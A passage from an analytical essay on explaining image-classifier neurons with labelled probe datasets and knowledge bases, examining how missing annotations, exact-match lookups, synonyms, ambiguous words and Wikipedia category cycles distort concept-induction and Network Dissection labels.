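A hypothetical neuron fires on every picture with a clock and on no others. An annotator has labelled six pictures but overlooked the clocks in two of them.

| Picture | Neuron fires | Clock visible | Clock recorded | Table recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Living room 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Restaurant kitchen 1 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
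| Restaurant kitchen 2 | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| Bedroom | no | no | no | no |
| Street | no | no | no | no |

"Contains a clock" is true of exactly the pictures that activate the neuron, so its coverage should be 1. But the records omit the clocks in both restaurant kitchens, so its coverage is calculated as 4/6, or 0.67. "Contains a table" fails only on the second living room and gets 5/6, or 0.83, so the program names the neuron "table". Every recorded table is real, and the program searched correctly.

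The two kitchens whose clocks the annotators missed also make the neuron look polysemantic. If annotators overlook an object in a picture that does not activate the neuron, the score is too high instead. An unrecorded clock in the bedroom would be evidence against the name "clock", but it would not lower the score.

### Omissions that depend on the scene

In the example, both overlooked clocks are in restaurant kitchens, which is more harmful than the same number of omissions scattered at random. For example, suppose a second neuron fires strongly on 100 restaurant kitchens and stays quiet on 100 living rooms. Clocks are visible in 50 of the kitchens and 25 of the living rooms, so a clock is a weak but real sign that the neuron will fire. Now suppose the annotator overlooks 30 of the 75 clocks.

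| Annotation | Kitchens with a recorded clock | Living rooms with a recorded clock | Coverage of "clock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50 | 25 | 0.625 |
| 30 clocks missed evenly across both | 30 | 15 | 0.575 |
| 30 clocks missed, all in kitchens | 20 | 25 | 0.475 |

If annotators omit clocks evenly across rooms, the records contain fewer clocks than the pictures, but clocks are still recorded twice as often in kitchens as in living rooms. If all the omissions are in kitchens, clocks are recorded more often in living rooms, and they seem to predict that the neuron will not activate. "Clock" then scores lower than a nonsense word that appears on no list, which would score 0.5 because it correctly predicts no activation for all 100 living rooms.

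Testing the name on more pictures labelled by the same annotator would only reproduce the error. Random omissions even out over a large sample, but an annotator who finds restaurant kitchens difficult will keep omitting objects when labelling them.

The problem is worse because the networks in these studies are scene classifiers, and many of their late neurons fire mainly on a few kinds of scene. A neuron's positive and negative images therefore tend to show different scenes, so any annotator habit that varies with the scene affects the two sets differently.

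Such habits are well documented, at least for SUN. Barriuso and Torralba list restaurant kitchens, markets and laboratories among the hardest pictures to label, and home kitchens among the easier ones. Barriuso says she tended to skip pictures with many objects she could not name, and found distant background objects hardest to label. She also had a rule that she would label a tree in a street but not the same tree seen through a closed bedroom window. If ADE20K follows this rule, a neuron that responds to leaves will appear to fire on some bedrooms for no reason.

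The results of ADE20K's consistency test fit this pattern. Missing objects covered 2.6% of the pixels in the median image, but the mean was 5.9%, so a few images account for much of the missing area. Zhou and colleagues do not report which scenes those images show.

### One network explained with two datasets

The best-known evidence that explanations depend on the probe dataset comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues. They explained a classifier of 365 kinds of scene twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. About half of the 123 neurons they compared got very different names with the two datasets.

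Some of these pairs of labels are unrelated. Neuron 239 is labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Neuron 257 is labeled "tent" with ADE20K and "bus" with Pascal. The overlap is 0.279 for "bus" but only 0.042 for "tent", which barely passes Network Dissection's threshold. ADE20K also labels buses, as "autobus", but that label must have fitted the neuron no better than "tent" did. The overlap can differ a lot even when the labels agree, as with neuron 386, which is "autobus" with ADE20K at 0.067 and "bus" with Pascal at 0.200.

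The researchers also explained whole predictions by finding the concepts whose presence best predicted the network's answer. For "hockey arena", these concepts included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20K, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was among the top concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20K.

The third comparison used concept activation vectors. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each dataset and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean similarity was 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to a table, so the two vectors for a concept were, on average, close to perpendicular. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock".

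The vectors from both datasets detected their concepts reasonably well. On average, they ranked a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it 92.0% of the time for ADE20K and 88.1% for Pascal. This makes the low similarity harder to interpret. In a layer of several hundred neurons, many directions can separate the same pictures about equally well, so two vectors may point different ways and still both pick out rocks. But anyone who uses the direction itself as the meaning of "rock" gets a different meaning from each dataset.

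Missing labels may not explain all of this, because the two datasets also contain different pictures. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20K's tend to show the whole room. Annotators recorded a dog in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images, probably mostly because Pascal has more pictures of dogs. Zhou and colleagues count 5.1 object classes per image for Pascal-Context, a version of Pascal with the same number of images, and 9.9 for ADE20K. The lower count could be due to simpler pictures, less thorough annotation or both.

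Ramaswamy and colleagues also showed that the choice of probe images matters even without concept labels. They retrained the last layer of the scene classifier on each probe dataset to predict the original network's answers. The copy matched the original on 75.7% of ADE20K images but only 63.7% of Pascal images. In a similar test on a bird classifier, where the probe images resembled the training images, the copy matched on 89.3%. Annotators' omissions cannot explain these differences, because the copies never used the annotations.

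The comparison therefore shows that an explanation depends on the probe dataset as a whole, but it does not show how much of the effect comes from incomplete labels. Measuring that would require keeping the images fixed and changing only the labels. The Kansas State group could have tried this after paying crowd workers to add missing labels to 1,050 ADE20K images for *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, but it used the improved labels to check its existing names rather than to derive the names again.

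## Matching annotation labels to knowledge-base entries

An object that the annotator recorded can still be lost in the next step, when a program looks up its name in the knowledge base. The difficulty of this lookup depends on where the names come from. Yuan (2024) points out that some image datasets take their labels from structured vocabularies such as WordNet, while others use plain words. A WordNet label already comes with a definition, but a program still has to find the right entry for a plain word.

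The Kansas State method has always used a simple lookup. An earlier paper by Sarker, Hitzler and others, *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017), linked ADE20K's object names to SUMO, a knowledge base that experts maintain by hand. The researchers deliberately kept the mapping "very simple" to show that even a straightforward approach gives interesting results. For the neuron studies, the group switched to the Wikipedia hierarchy and matched names by edit distance.

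### Edit distance

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two words is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into the other. Turning "brocoli" into "broccoli" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1.

A program computes the distance by starting with the beginnings of the two words and extending them one character at a time. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ characters of one word and the first $j$ characters of the other. If either number is zero, the distance is simply the other number. Otherwise

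$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\},$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two latest characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement.

"Dish_rag" and "dish_rack" share their first five characters, so it is enough to compare "rag" with "rack".

| | (nothing) | r | a | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
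| r | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| g | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right cell gives the answer, 2. One way to get there is to replace "g" with "c" and then add "k".

Dalal and colleagues use exact matching, which corresponds to a distance of 0. *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues from the same group, describes the procedure in more detail. For each image, they create a small ontology (a knowledge base written in formal logic) that lists only the objects in that image. After matching the object names, they use ECII's "combine ontologies" function to merge all the small ontologies with the Wikipedia hierarchy.

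### What exact matching misses

When Sarker and colleagues built the hierarchy, they replaced the spaces and most of the punctuation in Wikipedia's names with underscores, so a label such as "fire_hydrant" can match a two-word name. But this doesn't help when one source writes a compound as one word and another writes it as two. The ADE20K results contain "cross_walk" and "dishrack", while the SUN2012 results contain "crosswalk" and "dish_rack". Unless the hierarchy includes both spellings of a compound, at least one study's label has no match.

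Plurals are probably a bigger problem. The classes in the hierarchy are Wikipedia's categories, which often have plural names, such as "German inventors", whereas annotators mostly write "door" or "chair". Sarker and colleagues compared their hierarchy with SUMO and with DBpedia, another knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, and found only 22 names identical in all three, although even the smallest, DBpedia, has 1,183 classes. "Sport" is a class in both SUMO and DBpedia but is not among the 22, presumably because Wikipedia's category is "Sports". Sarker and colleagues say such differences are to be expected, since experts maintain SUMO and DBpedia while anyone can edit Wikipedia's categories.

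Wikipedia's articles don't fill these gaps, because only categories become classes in the hierarchy. An article title, such as "Albert Einstein", becomes an individual thing, so an object may have a long article and still have no class for its label to match.

A looser threshold would recover some of these matches, at a price.

| Pair of names | Edit distance | Same kind of object? |
|---|---|---|
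| bowl, bowls | 1 | yes |
| cross_walk, crosswalk | 1 | yes |
| plank, plant | 1 | no |
| knife, knives | 2 | yes |
| pillar, pillow | 2 | no |
| dish_rag, dish_rack | 2 | no |
| dishcloth, dish_rag | 5 | yes |
| building, edifice | 6 | yes |

An edit-distance threshold of 1 would match "bowls" to "bowl", but it would also match "plank" to "plant". Matching "knives" to "knife" would require a threshold of 2, which would also match "pillar" to "pillow" and "dish_rag" to "dish_rack". These errors are realistic, since the words in all three incorrect pairs appear in neuron labels from the two studies. No threshold would separate correct matches from incorrect ones, because edit distance measures spelling, and synonyms are often spelled completely differently.

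A short word would also be similar in spelling to many of the two million class names, so exact matching is a reasonable choice. It misses many correct matches but never confuses two words that merely look alike, although it can still link a word to the wrong meaning.

### Labels without a match

In the SUN2012 study, Sen Sarma and colleagues labelled neuron 60 "brocoli, cheese", with a coverage of 0.979. If the program discarded every label without an exact match, the misspelled "brocoli" could appear in the results only if the Wikipedia hierarchy had a class with that spelling.

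Neither the group's papers nor the introductory page for the *ECII* source code explains what happens to an unmatched label, though the page lists combining ontologies among the program's functions.

Unmatched labels appear to remain in the results as separate classes. The tutorial's full list of SUN2012 labels also includes "bottle_soap", "car_rear", "cabinet_dresser" and "person_walking", which look like an annotator's shorthand rather than Wikipedia categories. In the ADE20K results, neuron 46 is labeled "Casserole", with a capital letter, and neuron 58 is labeled "plank, casserole", without one. This difference in capitalization may have kept Wikipedia's category separate from the annotators' word.

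The published labels match what the simplest way of combining two ontologies would produce. A program could put all the statements from both into one file, which would merge classes with identical names and leave all other classes unchanged. This explanation is only an inference from the labels, and a few odd category names in Wikipedia could account for some of them.

Suppose a neuron responds to vegetables. It fires on ten pictures, six with carrots and four with broccoli, and does not fire on ten others that show no vegetables. The label "carrot" has a match in the hierarchy, but the misspelled label "brocoli" does not.

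| Description | Coverage if the program discards "brocoli" | Coverage if "brocoli" becomes a separate class |
|---|---|---|
| vegetable | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| carrot | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| brocoli | not available | 0.70 |

With a correct match, "vegetable" would score 1. In both columns, the program leaves the four broccoli pictures out of "vegetable" because the knowledge base does not classify "brocoli" as a vegetable. If the program keeps the label, it can still use it to name a neuron that responds only to broccoli. Discarding the label has the same effect as if the annotator had never noticed the broccoli.

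A label can pass a test on new pictures even if it has no connection to the hierarchy. Sen Sarma and colleagues used Google's image search to retrieve pictures for "brocoli, cheese", and 93.75% of them activated neuron 60. The search presumably returned broccoli despite the misspelling.

This may apply to more than a few misspelled labels. Nearly all the labels in both studies are lower-case and look like object names from the annotations, such as "soap_dish" and "utensils_canister". Sarker and colleagues' class names begin with a capital and are often broader, such as "Human habitats". This is weak evidence, because the researchers may have changed the capitals when preparing their tables. But if most of the winning labels are the annotators' words, the hierarchy of two million classes contributed less to the explanations than a reader might expect from its size.

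### One object under several names

Even when every label has a match, two labels for the same thing may match different classes. Gogleva, Tamma and Payne (2022) say duplicate entries are a common problem in knowledge bases that combine several datasets, and they wrote a program, OntoMerger, to remove them. Its input must include a list of known equivalences, so someone has to identify which entries mean the same thing.

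ADE20K supplies part of such a list, because one entry can contain several WordNet synonyms. The entry for buildings is "building, edifice", and the one for toilets is "toilet, can, commode, crapper, pot, potty, stool, throne". This probably explains why "crapper" appears in neuron 36's label, "tap, crapper". It would also explain why neuron 0 is labeled "building" and neuron 63 "edifice, skyscraper". If the pipeline made each synonym a separate class, it lost the information that "building" and "edifice" share an entry.

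How synonyms affect the evidence depends on how the pipeline records them. If it records every synonym for every image, "building" and "edifice" apply to the same images, so they always have the same coverage. Neither term loses evidence, but the program has no basis for choosing between them. The choice still affects the later test, because an image search for "edifice" returns different pictures from a search for "building".

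Duplicates can also take up space in a description. Neuron 8 in the SUN2012 study is labelled "toy, plaything", which uses two words for the same thing where the program could have added a second object. Neurons 1 and 2 are labelled "microwave, microwave" and "dock, dock". Each of these two labels presumably combines duplicate classes whose names became identical when the researchers cleaned them up.

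If each image is labeled with only one of the synonyms, the evidence is split between them. "Dishcloth" and "dish_rag" appear in separate labels in the ADE20K study, though the published tables don't show whether they appear on separate images. Suppose they do, and a neuron fires on 40 images of kitchens with a dishcloth but not on 160 images without one. The annotator wrote "dishcloth" for 24 of the kitchens and "dish_rag" for the other 16, and recorded sinks in 36 of the kitchens and 4 of the other images.

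| Description | Kitchens that fit | Other images that fit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| dishcloth and dish_rag merged | 40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| sink | 36 | 4 | 0.96 |
| dishcloth | 24 | 0 | 0.92 |
| dish_rag | 16 | 0 | 0.88 |

The program names the neuron "sink", even though the annotator found every dishcloth and gave it a correct name. A hierarchy can repair this kind of split if it puts both words under a shared class, such as "cleaning cloth", which would then have a coverage of 1. This works only if both labels match entries in the knowledge base.

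Synonyms also affect how researchers count their results. Dalal and colleagues remove duplicates before comparing methods, because repeated concepts "may not add any new insights", but they identify duplicates by spelling. Their 19 distinct confirmed labels from concept induction include both "skyscraper" and "edifice, skyscraper", although every skyscraper is an edifice. GPT-4's 14 labels include "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene", "Bathroom" and "Bathroom Interior", and "Street Scene" and "Urban Street Scene". Counting by meaning would give roughly 18 and 11, which would slightly extend concept induction's lead.

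The comparison between target images and other images has a similar weakness. Pictures that people would call buildings count as "other" images for neuron 0 if they came from a search for "edifice, skyscraper". This overlap does little to explain why neuron 0 was the only confirmed neuron to fail the Mann–Whitney test, because searches for "edifice" or "skyscraper" supplied less than a tenth of the other images. Even if all of those pictures activated the neuron, leaving them out would reduce its activation rate on other images only from 72.3% to about 70%.

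Dalal's *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge* proposes grouping neurons that have related labels. Neurons 0 and 63, for example, would together indicate a building when both are active. This treats "building" and "edifice" as related only after the labels have been chosen, so it can't recover a description that wasn't chosen because its evidence was split between related labels.

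### Labels at different levels of detail

Two labels can also differ because one is more specific, as when one annotator writes "chair" and another writes "swivel chair" for the same object. Both are correct, but the program can determine that a swivel chair is a chair only if the hierarchy includes that relation. The edit distance between "swivel_chair" and "chair" is seven characters.

Suppose a neuron fires on 50 rooms with chairs and does not fire on 50 streets. In 20 of the rooms, the only chairs are swivel chairs. If the hierarchy places "swivel_chair" under "chair", the description "chair" has a coverage of 1. If "swivel_chair" has no match, those 20 rooms count as having no chair, and the coverage falls to 0.8. This probably happens with SUN2012, which has both "cars" and "car_rear" as labels. A picture labelled only "car_rear" would then not count as showing a car.

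Daniels, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Explainable Deep Neural Models Using External Knowledge Graphs*, took more trouble over the matching. They linked ADE20K's 1,268 names for whole objects to WordNet with a partly automatic procedure and corrected the results by hand. WordNet groups synonyms into a single entry, so their method merged "bowl" and "bowls", which ADE20K treats as separate labels. (The creators of Visual Genome also linked their object names to WordNet.)

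Some of ADE20K's labels are very specific, such as "silver bird statue". If WordNet had no entry for a label, Daniels and colleagues linked it to the closest broader entry. The broader entry is less detailed but still correct, since a silver bird statue is a statue.

However, moving up the hierarchy can lead to classes that are too general to be informative. One of the ten explanations in the 2017 study with SUMO used the class "SelfConnectedObject", which is directly below "Object". The researchers defend the class as meaningful in the context of SUMO, but most readers would learn little from being told that a picture contains a self-connected object.

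A subtler problem arises when only one member of a broader class appears in the data. Daniels and colleagues give the example of "wall", which WordNet places under "partition". ADE20K contains other partitions, but if walls were the only ones, both labels would apply to exactly the same images. A program could then report that a neuron detects partitions, even though the neuron had never been tested on other kinds, such as folding screens. To avoid this, Daniels and colleagues removed broader classes that had only one narrower class in the data. In the example, this would put "wall" directly under "structure".

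They also tested whether the extra classes help identify scenes. A simple classifier that received the annotators' object lists named the scene correctly for 91.0% of images, and adding WordNet's broader classes left its accuracy at 91.0%. The broader classes follow from the objects, so they add no information about the image. They still matter for explanations, because a search program can return "silverware" only if that class exists and the forks and spoons are linked to it.

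### Merging concepts with ConceptNet

Checking 1,268 labels by hand is feasible, but larger vocabularies need an automatic way to find labels that mean the same thing. In *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (2024), Guan, Lécué and colleagues used ConceptNet, a knowledge base of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Their version of ADE20K has 1,105 concepts, including objects, scenes, parts and colours. They looked up these concepts in ConceptNet, using approximate matching for only 0.1% of them, and added every concept within two links.

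The researchers then computed an embedding for each concept, a list of numbers chosen so that concepts with similar links in ConceptNet get similar numbers. They grouped concepts with similar embeddings into clusters and used one member of each cluster to represent the rest. They tried four embedding methods and several numbers of clusters, and measured how well the merged concepts fitted the 512 neurons in a layer of a scene classifier.

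| Embedding method | Gain with 160 clusters | Best gain | Clusters at best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 20.1% | 26.3% | 168 |
| TransD | 17.0% | 25.3% | 180 |
| DistMult | 22.2% | 23.9% | 175 |
| ProjE | 19.9% | 23.9% | 169 |

Guan and colleagues define the gain in overlap as $(B-A)/A$, where $A$ is the overlap before merging and $B$ the overlap afterwards. With a gain of 26.3%, an overlap of 0.10 becomes 0.126. The paper's abstract describes the result as "over 23% point gain", which could wrongly suggest that an overlap of 0.10 rose to 0.33.

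Guan and colleagues conclude that between 168 and 180 clusters work best. They write that with fewer clusters the method merges less closely related concepts, and with more it leaves some equivalent concepts apart. With 160 clusters, the gain is still between 17% and 22%, even though by their account the method is already merging unrelated concepts. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on merging only equivalent concepts.

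Merging can raise the overlap even when the concepts have different meanings. Suppose a neuron responds to every chair and every table in a dataset, and the two cover equal areas. "Chair" alone has an overlap of 0.5. If the method merges the two and keeps "chair" as the name, the overlap becomes 1, but the explanation is wrong about half of what the neuron responds to. Random clusters of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from this effect, but Guan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

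The number of clusters is also a reason for doubt. If 168 clusters cover all 1,105 concepts, each contains between six and seven concepts on average, and few household objects have that many synonyms in ADE20K. An armchair is one kind of chair, so even the paper's main example, "armchair" and "chair", is not a pair of synonyms, although Guan and colleagues say the two convey identical meanings. The merged label is true of both if "chair" represents the cluster, but false of most kitchen chairs if "armchair" does.

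Guan and colleagues also checked whether merging helps to explain the network's mistakes. If the network mistakes a bedroom for a utility room, for example, the concepts its neurons detect should fit utility rooms better than bedrooms. They compared the detected concepts with those that both ADE20K and ConceptNet associate with each scene. The detected concepts fitted the wrong answer better for 78.5% of mistakes before merging and 81.2% afterwards, by one of three measures. The second measure rose from 69.9% to 74.7%, and the third fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. These changes are much smaller than the gain in overlap.

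## Words with several meanings

An exact match shows only that two names have the same spelling. Many everyday words are polysemous, which means they have several meanings. A "trolley", for example, can be a tram or a small cart. Suppose an annotator writes "trolley" for a cart in a kitchen, and the knowledge base has a class "trolley" for trams. The edit distance between the two names is 0, the best possible result, so nothing about the match suggests a mistake. A person could infer from the oven and the sink on the same list that this isn't a tram, but the program looks up each label separately.

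### Same spelling, different meaning

Sarker and colleagues list the 22 names that match exactly across their Wikipedia hierarchy, SUMO and DBpedia, along with some of each name's broader classes in each knowledge base. At least four of the names don't mean the same thing in all three.

| Name | Broader class in SUMO | Broader class in DBpedia | Broader class in the Wikipedia hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
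| Sound | body of water | document | consciousness, mind |
| Painting | colouring, covering | artwork | arts |
| Medicine | biologically active substance | thing | health care |
| Grape | fruit | flowering plant | edible fruits |

"Sound" means an inlet of the sea in SUMO, probably a recording in DBpedia, and a sensation in the Wikipedia hierarchy. "Painting" means an activity in SUMO and a picture in DBpedia. Sarker and colleagues discuss only the five names that begin with B, whose meanings agree fairly well. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate for image labels, and annotators use fewer abstract words than this list contains.

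Wikipedia's editors often distinguish between meanings of a word by adding another word in brackets. Sarker and colleagues replaced the brackets with underscores, so a category called "Cranes (machines)" would become "Cranes__machines". An annotator's plain word can therefore exactly match only a class whose name doesn't show which meaning the editors intended.

Some of the synonyms in ADE20K are also names for other objects. Its entry for toilets includes "can", "pot", "stool" and "throne", and its entry for cars includes "machine". A program that turns each synonym into a separate label would also label every toilet as a stool.

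For example, suppose a neuron fires on 40 kitchens with bar stools and does not fire on 60 other pictures, 30 of which are bathrooms with toilets. None of the 60 contains a stool in the ordinary sense, so "stool" should have a coverage of 1. Because the program counts the 30 bathrooms as pictures with stools, it calculates a coverage of 0.7.

### Ambiguous words and polysemantic neurons

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by WordNet entries, has two classes named "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. The classes have different WordNet identifiers, but a program that stores only the names would merge them. Suppose a probe dataset contains 50 photographs of each kind of crane, among many other pictures.

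| Photographs that fire the neuron | Overlap with "crane", both meanings merged | Best overlap with a single meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All the birds | 0.5 | 1 |
| All the birds and all the machines | 1 | 0.5 |

The first neuron is simple, but the merged label makes it seem to miss half the cranes. The second neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to two unrelated things, but it gets a perfect score because the English word "crane" covers both. A researcher who relied on the score would call the first neuron a poor crane detector and the second a clean one.

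Some object lists avoid this problem by recording each word's meaning as a number. A list from Stanford links the noun "address" to its fifth meaning in WordNet and "apricot" to its second. A program that always chose the first meaning would get both wrong.

### Trams in a beauty salon

A real case comes from *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024), which compared GPT-4's and ECII's explanations for 45 pairs of image groups and found that people preferred GPT-4's. Each group contained eight ADE20K images of one kind of scene, such as beauty salons in group A and forest paths in group B. Each explanation listed seven concepts meant to describe what group A has and group B lacks.

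For the human explanations, three people looked at the images without seeing the annotators' object names. The researchers chose the concepts that all three mentioned, then those that two mentioned, and filled any remaining places at random. ECII and GPT-4 received only the object names. The researchers asked GPT-4 for generic concepts, similar to the classes in the middle of ECII's hierarchy.

They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each of them $5. Each person saw 15 of the 45 pairs and answered three questions about each, choosing between two explanations at a time. Five further questions, in which one of the explanations consisted of random words, checked whether people were paying attention. The researchers excluded the 35 people who failed more than one of these checks, which left 265. (Their breakdown of the checks adds up to 310 people, but the vote totals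 match 265.)

| Comparison | Votes | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Human against ECII | 3,282 to 693 | 83% |
| Human against GPT-4 | 2,762 to 1,213 | 69% |
| GPT-4 against ECII | 2,514 to 1,461 | 63% |

GPT-4 beat ECII on 31 of the 45 pairs, lost on 12 and tied on two. It lost the beauty salon pair by 66 votes to 22. ECII's explanation was "Ceiling, Floor, Hair dryer, Mirror, Sink, Swivel chair, Wall". GPT-4's was "Interior Decor, Furniture, Lighting Fixtures, Home Appliances, Building Structures, Personal Care Items, Public Transport".

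The object names for the salon images included "streetcar", "tram", "tramcar" and "trolley car". Barua and colleagues suggest that these names, along with "swivel chair" and "armchair", may be why GPT-4 proposed the concept "Public Transport". They call this "one potential reason", and also suspect that asking for seven distinct concepts led GPT-4 to add irrelevant ones.

Barua and colleagues do not explain why a beauty salon would have a tram. Most likely, one of the pictures shows a hairdresser's trolley, the small cart that holds brushes and dryers, and someone filed it under the wrong meaning of "trolley". Looking up the salon images could settle whether this inference is right, because ADE20K's records keep the annotator's original word separate from the standard name, but Barua and colleagues do not report doing so. The picture might instead show a real tram through the window, though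 Barriuso's rule against labelling anything behind a closed window makes this less likely.

If the inference is right, the mistake happened before GPT-4 was involved. GPT-4 might have inferred the correct meaning of "trolley" from the mirrors and hair dryers, but "tram" and "tramcar" strongly indicated the vehicle. The four names probably all come from one entry, although they look like four separate pieces of evidence.

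ECII received the same object names but did not include a tram in its explanation, perhaps because the trolley was rare. The researchers ranked ECII's concepts by F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r},$$

where $r$ is the share of group A's images that have the concept, and $p$ is the share of all images with the concept that belong to group A. If one of the eight salon images has a "tram" and no forest path does, then $p=1$ and $r=1/8$, which gives a score of 0.22. A mirror recorded in all eight salons and no forest path scores 1. This protects ECII from an occasional wrong meaning, but not from one that affects every picture of a salon.

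The vote doesn't show how much harm "Public Transport" did, because most of GPT-4's other concepts were too vague to suggest a salon. ECII also won three other pairs by wider margins, including hotel rooms against cockpits, which it won by 79 votes to 11. The participants could also see the pictures and notice that there was no tram, whereas a person who reads only a neuron's label can't check it this way.

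### How a wrong meaning spreads upward

When a program links an object to the wrong entry, the object also inherits every class above that entry. ADE20K's records, for example, list 11 broader classes above "truck", from "motor vehicle" through "wheeled vehicle", "vehicle" and "conveyance, transport" to "entity".

When a program links a word to the wrong meaning, some of the inherited classes can still be correct. If it links a construction crane to the bird, it wrongly classifies the crane as a bird, an animal and a living thing, but correctly classifies it as a physical object. The classes that both meanings share are correct, but they are usually too general to explain anything.

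The false classes can also connect unrelated pictures. Suppose a neuron responds to large panes of glass, which nobody has annotated, so glass is not a candidate explanation. The neuron fires on 20 salons with large mirrors and 20 streets with shop windows, but not on 40 bedrooms. Every salon has a trolley that a program has wrongly linked to trams, and every street has a bus. "Tram" and "bus" each sort 60 of the 80 pictures correctly, for a coverage of 0.75. "Public transport" includes both classes in the hierarchy and gets a coverage of 1, even though the neuron responds to glass.

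### How the Wikipedia hierarchy was built

To build the Wikipedia hierarchy, Sarker and colleagues first tried a program that started at Wikipedia's top category and followed the links down page by page, which took about five days. After they imported a downloadable copy of Wikipedia's database instead, producing the hierarchy took about an hour.

Each subcategory became a subclass of the category above it, and each article's subject became a member of all the article's categories. The article on Albert Einstein, for example, belonged to 148 categories in January 2020.

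Wikipedia's categories also contain cycles. For example, "1949 establishments in Asia" and "1949 establishments in India" were subcategories of each other. Since members of a class belong to every class above it, the two classes would have the same members, and a company founded in Japan in 1949 would count as founded in India.

To remove the cycles, Sarker and colleagues started at the top category, "Main topic classifications", and worked down one level at a time. They discarded any link that would complete a cycle, such as one that places A under E when A contains B and B contains E. Which link they discarded depended on the order in which the search reached the classes. In the 1949 example, a search that reached India first would discard the true link and keep the false one.

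| | With cycles | Without cycles | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,901,708 | 1,860,342 | 2.2% |
| Links from a class to a broader class | 5,962,463 | 3,973,845 | 33.4% |
| Links from an article to a class | 57,335,031 | 27,991,282 | 51.2% |

Sarker and colleagues give the last loss as 0.5%, apparently because they wrote a proportion as a percentage. Image labels match classes rather than articles, so the second row matters more for explaining neurons. If a true link is missing, an object does not inherit a class it should have, which has the same effect as an annotator leaving out a label.

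*SUBMASSIVE* (2024) describes a later method that tries to break cycles in large knowledge bases while removing as few links as possible. This would preserve more of the hierarchy, but the removed links are not necessarily the false ones.

### Categories that group things by topic

Wikipedia's categories help readers find related articles, so many of them group things by topic. Many of the links were therefore never intended to mean "is a kind of", and removing cycles doesn't fix them.

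| Category | Broader category | Is it a kind of the broader category? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Foods | yes |
| Aircraft | Vehicles by type | yes |
| Wine | Fermented drinks | yes |
| Spacecraft | Spaceflight | no |
| Tax | Government finances | no |
| Building | Construction, Engineering | no |
| Death | Life | no |

All of these come from the 22 names that Sarker and colleagues compared. For about ten of the 22, every broader Wikipedia category the researchers list is a topic rather than a kind of thing.

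Exact matching probably makes this problem worse because it doesn't link annotators' singular labels to plural category names, which usually belong to categories that collect things of one kind. Categories with singular names, such as "Opera", are usually about a topic, so the labels that match are more likely to match topics. The category "Building" may also be a case of polysemy, since its place under "Construction" and "Engineering" fits the activity of building at least as well as it fits a house.

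An object can inherit false classes even when its label has the right meaning. Sarker and colleagues list "Society" as a class above "Building". If a program links the annotators' label "building" to the class "Building", every street with a building also counts as containing "society", and "society" becomes a candidate description for any neuron that responds to buildings.

The problem can grow with the number of broader classes. The hierarchy places "Fish" directly under 114 classes and "City" under 42, and each of those classes has broader classes of its own. A path that begins with a true "is a kind of" link can pass through a topic a few steps later, and every class above that point may be wrong for the class where the path began.

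Sarker and colleagues tested the Wikipedia hierarchy by using it to explain the differences between groups of ADE20K images, such as markets and warehouses. In five such tasks, the average coverage of ECII's descriptions was at least as high with this hierarchy as with SUMO. For mountains against markets and workrooms, for example, it was 0.61 with the Wikipedia hierarchy and 0.53 with SUMO.

The program calculates coverage from the classes that each image inherits, so a false link can raise the score as easily as a true one. Some of the high scores are also uninformative. In one task, the program had to distinguish four workrooms from 55 warehouses, and the average coverage with the Wikipedia hierarchy was 0.93. A description that fits no image would also score 0.93 (55/59).

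### The second lookup

After ECII chooses a label, the researchers search for that word on Google to find images. The search receives only the word, not the class that ECII used, so it returns pictures of whichever meanings are common on the web. Barua concedes in *Concept Induction Using LLMs*, a summary of doctoral research, that checking labels against Google's images "can have anomalies" and may not show the concept that the neuron responds to.

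The names of parts are especially risky search terms. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2017) note in *Scene Parsing through ADE20K Dataset* that ADE20K sometimes names even the parts of parts. "Stem", "body" and "mouth" all appear in neuron labels, and each is ambiguous without the object it belongs to. Dalal and colleagues use "door" to illustrate exact matching, but according to Dataset Ninja, a website that describes image datasets, ADE20K uses that word both for a door in a room and for part of a car.

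Four labels from the ADE20K study could be wrong in this way. Dalal and colleagues do not specify the intended meanings, but GPT-4's labels for the same neurons are a clue, because GPT-4 used the object names from the same strongly activating images.

| Neuron | ECII's label | Target images that fire it | Other images that fire it | GPT-4's label | Images for GPT-4's label that fire it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
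| 17 | stem | 30.8% | 31.8% | Dining Room | 93.7% |
| 53 | pylon, posters | 11.5% | 17.3% | Street Scene | 57.3% |
| 25 | spatula, nuts | 2.4% | 0.9% | Kitchen | 21.6% |
| 42 | pillar, stretcher | 52.1% | 42.2% | Living Room | 48.8% |

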